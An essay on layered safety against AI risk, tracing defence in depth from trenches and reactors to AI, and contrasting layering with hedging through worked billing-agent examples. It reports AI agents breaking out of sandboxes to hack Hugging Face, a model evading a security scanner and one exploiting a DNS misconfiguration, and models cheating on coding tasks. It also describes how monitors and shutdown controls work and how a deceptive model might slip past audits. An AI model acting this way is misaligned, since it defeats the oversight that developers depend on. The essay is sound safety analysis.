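# Layered safety measures against AI risk, and when they become a way of avoiding hard decisions

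## What layered safety means and where the idea comes from

Defence in depth is the practice of placing several safeguards between a danger and the harm it could do, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Soldiers, nuclear engineers and computer-security specialists relied on it long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. AI developers have since adopted it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists that adoption first among its highlights.

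Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its billing software. An agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files as well as write answers, so its mistakes can directly affect the software. Four safeguards are meant to keep those mistakes from harming the company's customers.

The developer has trained the model to behave well. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the well-rated ones more frequent. If this works, the agent declines to write malicious code and does not delete a customer's records to clear an error message. The agent also runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no connection to the internet or to the live records. Training lowers the chance that the agent issues a destructive command, and if it issues one anyway, the sandbox limits the damage to a copy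 of the records.

Filters are separate programs that check the text going into and coming out of the model. If a user finds a wording that gets past the model's trained refusals, a filter may still block the request or the reply. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers combining refusal training and filters in this way. Monitors track what the agent does over time, often along with its written reasoning, and alert someone who can halt the run. They mostly serve to limit the damage once something has begun to go wrong.

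OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a similar arrangement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company relies on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) to make harmful actions less likely, security measures to limit what a system can reach, and monitoring to detect trouble. OpenAI itself counts four layers in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

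### From trenches to reactors to AI

The term "defense in depth" comes from the military. An army that defends in depth holds several lines instead of relying on one strong line, and each line slows the attacker. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to early in the history of warfare. The short history in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Defense in Depth*, by the agency's historian Thomas Wellock, starts with the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough.

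Nuclear engineers borrowed the vocabulary during the Second World War. Those responsible for the first plutonium reactors, at Hanford in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up what they called lines of defence: trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. If the backup shutdown system failed, a "last ditch" device would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators. In 1957 an official US study of reactor accidents called for multiple lines of defence, so that if one failed, two more would have to fail before the public was in danger. Wellock dates the first use of the phrase "defense in depth" to 1958, again at Hanford, and credits a 1965 letter to Congress by Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, with extending it to civilian reactors.

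At first the idea amounted to little more than walls between the radioactive material and the outside world. That was not enough, as the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) explains (the IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency), because nothing protected the walls. Engineers therefore added levels of equipment and procedure whose job was to keep the barriers intact. Early plants generally had three such levels. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 the standard scheme had five:

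1. Cautious design and good construction, to prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control systems that detect a deviation and correct it.
3. Safety systems, such as emergency cooling, for the accidents that designers foresaw.
4. Accident management, for conditions worse than the design allowed for.
5. Emergency response outside the plant, such as evacuation and control of food.

The last two levels are for cases where something has already gone badly wrong. Evacuation, for example, reduces the number of people hurt by a release of radiation but does not prevent the release. So the nuclear version of the idea covers measures that limit harm as well as measures that prevent it, and the monitor in the billing example is one that limits harm.

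Computer security adopted the same scheme to defend against human attackers. Drouin and colleagues describe layers that combine prevention, detection and response, arranged so that an intruder who breaches one layer still faces the next.

Layered safety has only recently been applied to AI. Many researchers had previously looked for *the* solution to alignment, a single technique dependable enough to rely on alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call this older outlook the "unitary model". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, made an early attempt at a layered approach when it asked readers for possible layers against catastrophic AI failures, which it defined as accidents or unintended uses causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One reply proposed four: a theoretical reason to believe that the method of building the system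 cannot produce dangerous motives, a thorough inspection before release, an environment in which the system physically cannot do harm, and close monitoring of its internals. Dung and Mai think the layered outlook is now more prominent than the unitary one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth as a core principle and cites aerospace and nuclear power among its models.

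### The Swiss cheese model

Most people who know the idea of layered safety know it through the Swiss cheese model, a picture developed by the English psychologist James Reason. After his death in February 2025, Flight Safety Australia wrote that his work had changed how people in aviation think about accidents. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports that he developed the model over about ten years and several versions.

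In *Human error*, Reason (2000) set out the Swiss cheese model for doctors. Each defence is a slice, and its holes are its weaknesses. Unlike holes in real cheese, these open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure by people in direct contact with the system. At Chernobyl, for example, the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can lie dormant for years. They include understaffing, unworkable procedures, and alarms that nobody trusts. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes,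 which keep coming however many are swatted, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

Both kinds could easily occur with the billing agent. An engineer who mutes the monitor's alerts commits an active failure. The latent condition behind it is the decision, made months earlier, to install a monitor that raises forty false alarms a night.

The picture is ambiguous about the role of chance. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the model, describes the holes as opening and closing at random. Reason's own article only partly fits that description. He insisted that mishaps are far from random, that they fall into recurrent patterns, and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. If he is right, some holes have a common cause, and those holes will tend to line up. For example, one round of staff cuts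 can reduce the number of operators, maintenance workers and inspectors at the same time. Nobody can therefore tell from the number of slices whether the protection is very good or very poor.

### How layers fail

A *layer* is one safeguard in such an arrangement. It may be technical, like the sandbox, or organisational, like a rule that a second engineer must approve every change to the billing system.

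Dung and Mai define a *failure mode* as a condition in which a safeguard has a non-negligible chance of failing. The condition counts as a failure mode even if the safeguard never fails. One of their examples concerns debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The method depends on truths being easier to argue for than falsehoods, so a world in which falsehoods are just as easy to defend is a failure mode of debate.

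Two layers have *independent failures* when one is equally likely to fail whether or not the other has. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, describes a familiar case in which a reviewer can catch a flaw that the developer overlooked, and a tester's trial attack can expose a flaw that both of them missed. This works to the extent that the three people tend to miss different things.

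The appeal of independence is a matter of multiplication. For any two layers A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If the failures are independent, the last term is just P(B fails). Two layers that each fail one time in ten then fail together 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 of the time. Out of a thousand harmful requests to the billing agent, a hundred get past the model's training, the filter stops ninety of those, and ten get through. To get that result from a single layer, a developer would need one that fails a tenth as often as either of these, which may be far harder to build. But the benefit of the second layer depends on how often it fails given that the first has failed. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the training misses, all hundred get through.

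A *common-cause failure* is one event or weakness that defeats several layers together. The IAEA's examples are fires, floods and earthquakes, any of which can start an accident and also disable the equipment for coping with it. Engineers protect against these events by keeping duplicate systems physically apart. Separation does not help when every copy shares a mistake in design or maintenance, so engineers also use diversity, meaning different kinds of equipment for the same job. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship. Four reasonably reliable engines make a total loss of power less likely than one excellent engine does, and a mixture of diesel and nuclear steam engines makes it even less likely, because a problem such as bad diesel fuel would stop only the diesel engines.

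The IAEA lists common-cause effects and software reliability among the things that are hard to quantify with probabilistic methods. The difficulty with software applies to AI safety layers too, since training, filters and automated monitors are all software.

### Three kinds of danger

In the multiplication above, "one time in ten" is a fixed property of a layer, like the burn-out rate of a light bulb. Whether that is reasonable depends on the threat the layer faces.

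It often is with *random faults*. For example, a disk fills up, the agent confuses two folders with similar names, or a tired operator overlooks an alarm. Nobody is deliberately exploiting the weaknesses in the layers. Nuclear designers could use general industrial experience to estimate how often many such events occur, and a company with enough records of its agent's ordinary work can do something similar.

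*Human misuse* is different because someone is looking for the holes. A person who is refused malicious code will keep trying other wordings. A filter that stops nine in ten harmful requests in a test may stop none from a person who has found its weakness, and that person may tell others. The Swiss cheese model fits this case less well because it draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. *In Defence of the Human Factor* applies the model to computer security and concludes that so much of information technology is broken that the holes can line up frequently. Layers can still be worth having against an attacker, since each one adds work, but how often they fail depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

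The remaining danger is an AI system that works against the safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that a model had taken steps to get around a security scanner and had stated this purpose in its written reasoning. In a much larger incident that month, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners saw a company that had neglected basic precautions. They can both be right, since the break-in required both the training and the sandbox to fail.

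Unlike the other two dangers, this one comes from a failure in training, which is itself one of the layers. The sandbox, the filters and the monitors then have to contain the model that training produced. Such a model may also be able to try more routes, and try them faster, than any human attacker.

The number of layers also depends on which of the three dangers is being considered. If a user asks the billing agent for malicious code to use elsewhere, the sandbox doesn't help, because the harm comes from text the user takes elsewhere. If the agent mixes up two folders, a filter for dangerous content will find nothing. Four safeguards may therefore amount to only two or three layers against any particular danger, so a count of layers means little unless we know which danger they are for.

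People who accept these definitions still disagree about what layering can do for AI. Defenders argue that no single safeguard will be reliable enough against a catastrophic danger, so stacking imperfect ones is the only realistic way to reach high safety. Others agree that the layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied, but only where the layers fail for separate reasons. Some critics argue that an extra safeguard can add risk by making a system more complicated or its operators less careful. Some also fear that layering becomes a substitute for solving the real problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems* describes a similar failure at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which the NRC let keep running with known safety problems on the grounds that an accident was unlikely or that a backup would probably soften it.

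## How defence in depth differs from hedging

A traveller who has not seen the forecast and packs an umbrella and sun cream is hedging. If it rains and the umbrella breaks, the sun cream is no help and the traveller gets wet. Packing an umbrella and a raincoat is defence in depth against rain, because the raincoat still works if the umbrella breaks, but the traveller then has no protection against sunburn.

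In defence in depth, every layer acts on the same danger in the same situation, so one layer can stop what another has let through. *Hedging* means spreading effort over measures suited to different possible situations, because it is unclear which one is real. People who hedge accept in advance that only some of their measures will turn out to matter. Dung and Mai describe layered techniques as redundant, meaning that each should be enough to ensure safety without the others. A measure in a hedge is enough only if the situation it suits turns out to be the real one.

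### A worked example

Suppose the company with the billing agent considers two situations equally likely. In situation A, the agent's only fault is that it makes ordinary mistakes. In situation B, it secretly works against the company's safeguards.

Measure 1 is a self-check in which the agent reviews each command before running it and flags anything that would destroy records. This fails 10% of the time in A, where the agent makes an ordinary mistake, and always fails in B, where the agent is deceptive and will not report itself. Measure 2 is a detector that searches the model's internal activity for signs of deception. It fails 10% of the time in B and always fails in A, because an ordinary mistake involves no deception.

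The self-check alone fails 1/2 × 10% + 1/2 × 100% = 55% of the time, and so does the detector alone. If the company uses both, a destructive command gets through only when both fail. In A the detector always fails, but the self-check fails only 10% of the time. In B the roles are reversed, so the two together fail 10% of the time in either case.

Suppose the company uses a sandbox and a human reviewer instead. Each fails independently 10% of the time, whatever the agent's reason for issuing the command, so they fail together 1% of the time in either situation.

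| Safeguards | Failure in A | Failure in B | Failure overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check alone | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| Detector alone | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Self-check and detector | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Sandbox and reviewer | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Going from 55% to 10% is a large gain. But in whichever situation is real, only one of the two measures provides any protection, so the self-check and the detector never both succeed against the same command. The sandbox and the reviewer both succeed 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and this overlap makes each a backup for the other.

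Overall failure rates can hide the difference between defence in depth and hedging. The self-check and the detector each fail 55% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about 30% of the time, but they do so only 10% of the time, so their failures are negatively correlated. This correlation appears only because the overall figures mix situations A and B, neither of which has a second layer. It could be mistaken for exceptionally good layering, since good layers should not fail together.

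The distinction is a matter of degree, because any failure can count as a "situation". A reviewer, for example, always fails in the situation where they are asleep. The useful question about any two measures is how often both would have stopped the same harm.

### Backup, budgets and new evidence

Blanken and Lepore (2012) give a military example in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*. An army is fighting enemy tanks from winter into spring. In winter, bad weather restricts its aircraft while its ground forces keep fighting. In spring, the thaw traps the ground forces in mud and the aircraft resume their attacks. An army with both can fight in either season, but it has little backup in either, since the winter weather would keep the aircraft from taking over if the ground forces were beaten in January.

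Blanken and Lepore call this portfolio diversification, and they use the same term for Germany's air defences in the Second World War, which combined fighter aircraft with anti-aircraft guns. But the fighters and guns were layers, because both could attack the same bombers on the same raid. A planner who knows only that a force is "diversified" therefore cannot tell whether it has any backup.

A hedge also splits a limited budget. Suppose the billing company can afford only two measures, and that two equally good, independent measures are available for each situation. If it buys both measures for A, it fails 1% of the time in A and always in B, which is 50.5% overall. If it buys one for each situation, it fails 10% of the time. If it knew that A was real, it could buy both measures for A and fail only 1% of the time. So in this example, even a company that hedges well fails ten times as often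 as one that knows which situation it is in.

A developer should still hedge until it knows which measure will work. Blanken and Lepore's rule is that a second unit is worth buying when *p*(1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is each unit's independent chance of success, *V* is the value of success and *C* is the cost of a unit. The second unit helps only when it succeeds and the first fails. The self-check succeeds 45% of the time. A second, independent measure with the same success rate would cut failures by 0.45 × 0.55, or about 25 percentage points. The detector cuts them by 45 points because all its successes come where the self-check fails.

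Hedging can be right even if the company believes that A is much more likely. If the probability of A is *q*, using both measures against A fails with probability 1 − 0.99*q*, which is lower than the hedge's 10% only when *q* is above about 91%. If *q* is 80%, concentrating on A fails about 21% of the time, compared with 10% for the hedge.

A developer that hedges between two possible risks should revise the hedge once it learns which one is real. If the real risk is ordinary mistakes, a detector meant for the other risk no longer contributes anything, and the money would do more good in a second measure against mistakes. With defence in depth, one layer's success doesn't make the others unnecessary, so the developer shouldn't dismiss its reviewer just because the sandbox held last month.

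### Research portfolios and deployed safeguards

Hedging suits alignment research because nobody knows what future AI systems will be like. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommends that different teams work under different assumptions. Experiments on today's systems should be informative if future systems resemble them, but otherwise researchers may do better to work out from first principles what would make a system safe. Krakovna accepts that some of this work might prove useless, and she values projects that cover reasonable assumptions others neglect. For example, she calls the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research somewhat controversial but quite useful, because no other group was exploring its combination of assumptions.

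Her essay also gives a small example of layering. Designers might give an AI system a direct rule that people need breathable air, and also teach it a general concept of harm that covers air pollution. If the system has learned the general concept badly, the direct rule still applies. Both safeguards act on the same danger in the same system.

*Core views on AI safety*, published in 2023 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a hedge across three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic's main task would be to speed up beneficial uses of AI. In intermediate ones, AI could cause a catastrophe but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would mainly work to find and spread safe training methods. In pessimistic ones, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves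 and so must not build one, and Anthropic would mainly gather evidence of this and warn others. Anthropic declined to bet on any one scenario and made it a top priority to learn which was real. Its research on safer training can help with that even if it fails, because Anthropic would treat the failure as a key sign of a pessimistic scenario.

When a deployed billing agent issues a command, the sandbox and the monitor around it are both running. A research project on detecting deception may protect the users of some later system, but only if the research succeeds, deception turns out to be the problem, and someone builds the result into a product. A company therefore can't count its research projects among the layers that protect its current customers.

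Deployed safeguards can still form a hedge, as the self-check and the detector do, and a research portfolio can include work on layers. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, recommends several lines of research into aligning models. It then describes AI control, which aims to make sabotage by a misaligned model as difficult as possible, as a second layer of defence in case that research is not finished in time.

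Hubinger also shows that revising a hedge takes evidence. In early 2024 he gave probabilities for three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model. He put 5–10% on training a model to predict text, and lowered this to 1–5% by late 2025, after models had grown a great deal without this happening. He had put 20–25% on training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, and he did not lower his concern about that because developers had done little such training, so there was little evidence either way.

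More recent evidence comes from the OpenAI model that got around a security scanner. It was built for long tasks, but its written reasoning revealed what it was trying to do. Hubinger considers this the easy kind of misalignment because people can see it, and he worries about models that hide it well. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that current alignment work is "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

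An agent that hides its opposition behaves like one that has none for as long as it can, which makes it hard to know when to revise a hedge. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a hedge going, but people could use the same argument to keep it forever. The best response is to fund research that could distinguish the scenarios. Anthropic hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would do so, and called it a big, risky bet.

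### How the two get mixed up

OscarD's *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (2025) defines defence in depth as spreading resources across several independent layers instead of building one that seems very secure. Hedging also spreads resources, so this definition already blurs the line between the two. OscarD then lists "hedging" among the reasons for layering, arguing that people are bad at proving that real systems are safe and so should not rely too much on any one line of defence. OscarD's example is software that may still contain an unknown flaw after experts have checked it carefully. That is a good reason to add a layer. But the added layer is not a hedge in the sense used here, because a safeguard that limits what an intruder can do after breaking in acts on the same attack as the checks on the code.

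Another of his reasons comes closer to hedging. He notes that several independent threats may each need their own layer. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing about a virus that spreads from animals, and surveillance of animal diseases would not stop somebody from building one. A government should probably do both, and keep doing them, since both threats are real, but it then has only one layer against each.

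A commenter on the essay, zeshen, replied that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a great one sometimes fails, and that they do not treat layering as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. OscarD answered that a limited budget still forces that choice. OscarD is right about budgets, but every safety measure competes for money, and that doesn't make a second barrier a hedge.

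Readers can mistake hedges for defence in depth even when the definition is careful. Rethink Priorities describes defence in depth as multiple redundant layers, each of which reduces the chance of catastrophe. The self-check and the detector both reduce the overall chance of disaster, so only the word "redundant" excludes them, which is easy to miss.

Dung and Mai mix defence in depth with hedging. They recommend using several safety techniques at once and keeping others in reserve in case conditions change. For example, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. This is sensible, but a method held in reserve gives no protection until someone switches to it, so it is a hedge rather than a layer of defence.

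They also propose combining debate with representation engineering, which finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty and adjusts them. In their tentative comparison, debate holds up against a model that only pretends to be aligned, and representation engineering does not. Representation engineering holds up in four conditions where debate does not:

- AI capabilities reach extreme levels or advance in sudden jumps.
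- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

Both are vulnerable if a model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training. Dung and Mai conclude that the pair covers almost all the failure modes, and they suggest layering representation engineering on top of debate.

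If none of these conditions holds, the two techniques could back each other up. If one condition holds, at most one technique is dependable, as in the billing example. If models both pretend to be aligned and collude, neither technique is dependable, so the combination offers the least backup where people would need it most.

Whole research agendas can cause the same confusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its defence-in-depth model groups research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. It has since added a fourth group, on making society more resilient, because harmful incidents kept increasing.

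Some of the research topics could lead to real layers. If someone wants an AI system's help in making a biological weapon, filters may have kept the relevant knowledge out of its training data. If they have not, a DNA supplier may still refuse the person's order. Other topics, such as chatbots that reinforce vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, have no bearing on this case. The available layers also depend on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues warn that users can remove its safeguards relatively easily, so society has to rely more on its own defences. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so research alone is not enough.

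### Hedging as a refusal to commit

In everyday English, hedging means avoiding commitment. An official who says a decision will come "in due course" is hedging in this sense, but has not prepared for anything.

A plan can hedge in the same way and still look layered. Suppose one manager at the billing company thinks the agent is clumsy, another thinks it is deceptive, and a third doubts that there is a problem. To avoid an argument, they put some money into each manager's favourite measure and call this "a layered approach to safety" in the annual report. Nobody has checked whether the measures act on the same danger, so they don't know whether they have defence in depth. The plan isn't much of a hedge either, because they haven't said how likely each manager is to be right or what evidence would make them shift the money. They have avoided a decision, but the list of measures in the report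 would look the same if they had made one.

Blanken and Lepore describe how the US Air Force and the US Army each developed a medium-range ballistic missile in the 1950s. A general said the two were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet". Blanken and Lepore attribute the duplication to each service's wish to expand and the government's limited knowledge of what the services were doing. Missiles that similar would have been a poor hedge, because a situation that made one useless would probably have made the other useless too.

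The case for deliberate hedging is stronger. Krakovna and Anthropic both start from the fact that people predict the behaviour of future AI systems badly, and with that much uncertainty, relying on a single approach is reckless. In the billing example, a company had to be about 91% sure which situation it was in before it made sense to concentrate on that one, and few people can claim that confidence about AI systems that do not yet exist. Rival projects can also expose a mistaken judgement. Blanken and Lepore recount that when the US Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, scientists at Los Alamos said it could not be done. Edward Teller promised that the competing laboratory at Livermore would deliver one within five years, and the Navy tested the resulting missile in 1962.

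The case for hedging is weaker for someone with very little to spend. OscarD points out that small efforts may bring increasing returns, so a funder with one full-time researcher may do better to keep that person on one problem. Hedging also works only for things that can be divided. Anthropic could fund research for all three of its scenarios at once, but it could not both build very advanced AI and refrain from building it, as the pessimistic scenarios require. It acknowledged this conflict in 2023, arguing that safety research needs large models but admitting that such research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. A company that spreads its research budget across scenarios still has to decide whether to train the next model.

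## The case for many imperfect safeguards

Defenders of layering admit that all their safeguards are flawed. Training sometimes produces a model that misbehaves, sandboxes leak, and monitors miss things. A failure rate of one in ten may be tolerable if the worst result is a damaged copy of some billing records, but not if it is a catastrophe. They doubt that anyone will perfect a single technique before developers depend on very capable systems, so they would combine several.

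### Why add another layer?

OscarD is suspicious of how popular defence in depth has become, but he also lists good reasons for it. One is that spending on any single layer brings diminishing returns. A country's thousandth nuclear warhead adds far less deterrence than its tenth, so the money might do more good in intelligence gathering or diplomacy. A developer that has spent a year closing the gaps in a filter will probably gain more from a first month of work on a monitor than from another month on the filter. This matters most to those with a lot of money relative to the size of the problem, because they will soon run out of cheap improvements to any one layer.

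Adding more people to one layer also has diminishing returns. Microbiologists, engineers and policy specialists can all help prevent pandemics, but they would get in each other's way if they all worked on the same layer. OscarD thinks AI safety would lose a lot if it drew only on theoretical computer science.

Another reason to use several safeguards is that even the best barrier may have a flaw nobody has found. Suppose tests show that a sandbox fails against one escape attempt in 1,000, but there is a 2% chance that the tests missed a flaw that makes the sandbox useless. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then about 2.1% (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001), and nearly all of that comes from the possible flaw. Making the sandbox ten times better on the tests would lower the chance only to about 2.0%. Adding a crude second barrier to the original sandbox, one that independently fails one time in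 ten, would lower it to about 0.21%.

This supports zeshen's reply to OscarD that safety engineers don't add barriers as an excuse for weak ones. In the example, the company keeps its excellent sandbox. As the sandbox does better on the tests, more of the remaining risk comes from problems the tests missed, and further work on the sandbox may never find them. OscarD accepts a similar point about arguments. He would much rather have one strong, simple argument that a superintelligent system is aligned than several vaguer ones, but he concedes that a strong argument is hard to find and that even a convincing one might contain a mistake.

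The variety of threats is another reason to have many safeguards, but safeguards against different threats don't always form layers, as with DNA screening and animal-disease surveillance. A safeguard that works against several threats is more useful because it adds a layer against each of them. The billing company's backups, for example, would help it recover whether a clumsy agent, a deceptive agent or a burglar had destroyed the records.

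A layer that never stops an attacker can still give defenders time to respond, a benefit that multiplying the layers' failure rates leaves out. OscarD notes that a few outposts are unlikely to stop an invading army, but they can delay it and warn the main defences. Suppose an agent can always break out of its sandbox but needs three hours to do so. If a monitor alerts staff within 30 minutes and they take another 30 minutes to decide what to do, they can stop the agent two hours before it gets out. Without the sandbox, the same alert might come too late.

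### OpenAI's four layers

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI explained how it applies defence in depth to its models. It named four layers: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful behaviour, and monitoring. The company relies on different layers at different stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

In the research stage, when OpenAI trains and tests the model, it can't yet be confident that the model is aligned, so it relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. It says that frontier models should train with no live internet access, and it uses several barriers to enforce this. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines (simulated computers) separate its work from the physical machine, and network boundaries cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to get through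 these barriers or to contact agents on the other side.

In the second stage, OpenAI's own employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, adds that employees can give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Tight isolation would make the model useless for these jobs, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring, particularly for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places. In the last stage, OpenAI releases the model to outside users, and alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model's access grows.

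Changing the balance in this way makes sense, but it relies heavily on evidence from the research stage. Much of OpenAI's reason for trusting a model with wider access is that the model behaved well in a sandbox. If the model behaves differently once it has real access, the sandbox will no longer be there to contain the problem. Monitoring has to catch it instead, so OpenAI also tests what it calls *monitorability*, which is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

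OpenAI made many of these arrangements after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which it took as a warning against relying on sandboxing alone. It now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including whenever employees use them with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how the monitoring worked in August. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

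IT之家 reports that OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch.

The isolation still failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in how DNS, the internet's address system, was configured and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. People who favour layering would see this as a reason to have monitoring and ways to shut models down, as well as stronger isolation.

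These measures carry a high *safety tax*, researchers' term for the money, time or performance given up for safety. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring system needs an estimated 20% on top of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and that the tighter security significantly delayed research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would amount to a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But even a rough safety case would be better than a list of layers, because someone has to argue that the layers are enough together.

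### Bumpers

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay by the alignment researcher Samuel Bowman, applies layering to the training process. The title refers to bowling, where a child who is new to the game will usually roll the ball into the gutter but will probably hit some pins if the lane has bumpers. Bowman doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict whether a given attempt will succeed, so he would rather catch failures and try again.

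Anthropic would train a model to be helpful and honest, and audit it several times during training, using many methods in parallel. Some methods examine the model's internals, while others prompt it outside its usual role as an assistant. If an audit finds a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, such as badly labelled training data or a reward that the model can earn by cheating. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, fix the cause and continue. Once a model passes, Anthropic releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. Bowman gives a small example in which partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training.

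Bowman doesn't think any one of these methods is robust enough to rely on, but he thinks half a dozen good ones would be enough for early AGI. By early AGI he means systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. To get past all the methods, a misaligned model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal patterns researchers can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities from artificial tests, and do all this without being much smarter than the people checking it.

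This plan depends on training working fairly often. Suppose half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, aligned models always pass the audits, and the audits miss 1% of misaligned ones. If Anthropic keeps retraining until a model passes, that model will be misaligned about 1% of the time. If only 5% of attempts produce an aligned model, the figure rises to about 16% with the same audits, because more of the models being audited are misaligned. If no attempt works, every model that passes is misaligned. Bowman therefore has to assume that existing techniques can align early AGI, at least in good conditions. He cites the behaviour of current models as evidence, but accepts that this may not last.

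The real odds could be worse than in this example, because the audits may start to miss more than 1%. Each round of retraining removes problems that the audits detect, so the problems that remain may increasingly be ones they miss. Bowman thinks a developer with a full set of excellent bumpers might go through thousands of rounds without much damage, but one with only two or three could be unlucky after a handful.

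Bowman also limits his argument to models below a certain level of capability. A model that is much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might find ways around the bumpers that no human tester would think of, and existing methods may be less able to align it. Bowman hopes that by the time such models exist, early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research. His case for many imperfect safeguards therefore covers only the period before then, and he admits that it largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

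Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is training and oversight meant to produce an aligned model. The second is a set of measures around the model, such as monitoring and access control, meant to limit harm if it is misaligned anyway. Bowman would also use safeguards outside the model, but is willing to choose them more selectively, based on evidence of how well aligned the model is. DeepMind's second line is more useful if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

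### Prevention, response and resilience

The layers discussed so far mostly belong to one developer. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies the idea to humanity as a whole and describes three layers. *Prevention* makes a catastrophe less likely to happen. *Response* makes a catastrophe less likely to grow into a severe global one. *Resilience* makes a global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone or prevent the survivors from recovering.

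Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Police work and limits on dangerous information might prevent it. If they fail, public-health agencies may contain the outbreak. If that fails too, people in isolated places with several years' worth of stored food may survive and rebuild. Extinction requires all three layers to fail, so its probability is

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it goes global, given a catastrophe) × P(it kills everyone, given that it went global).

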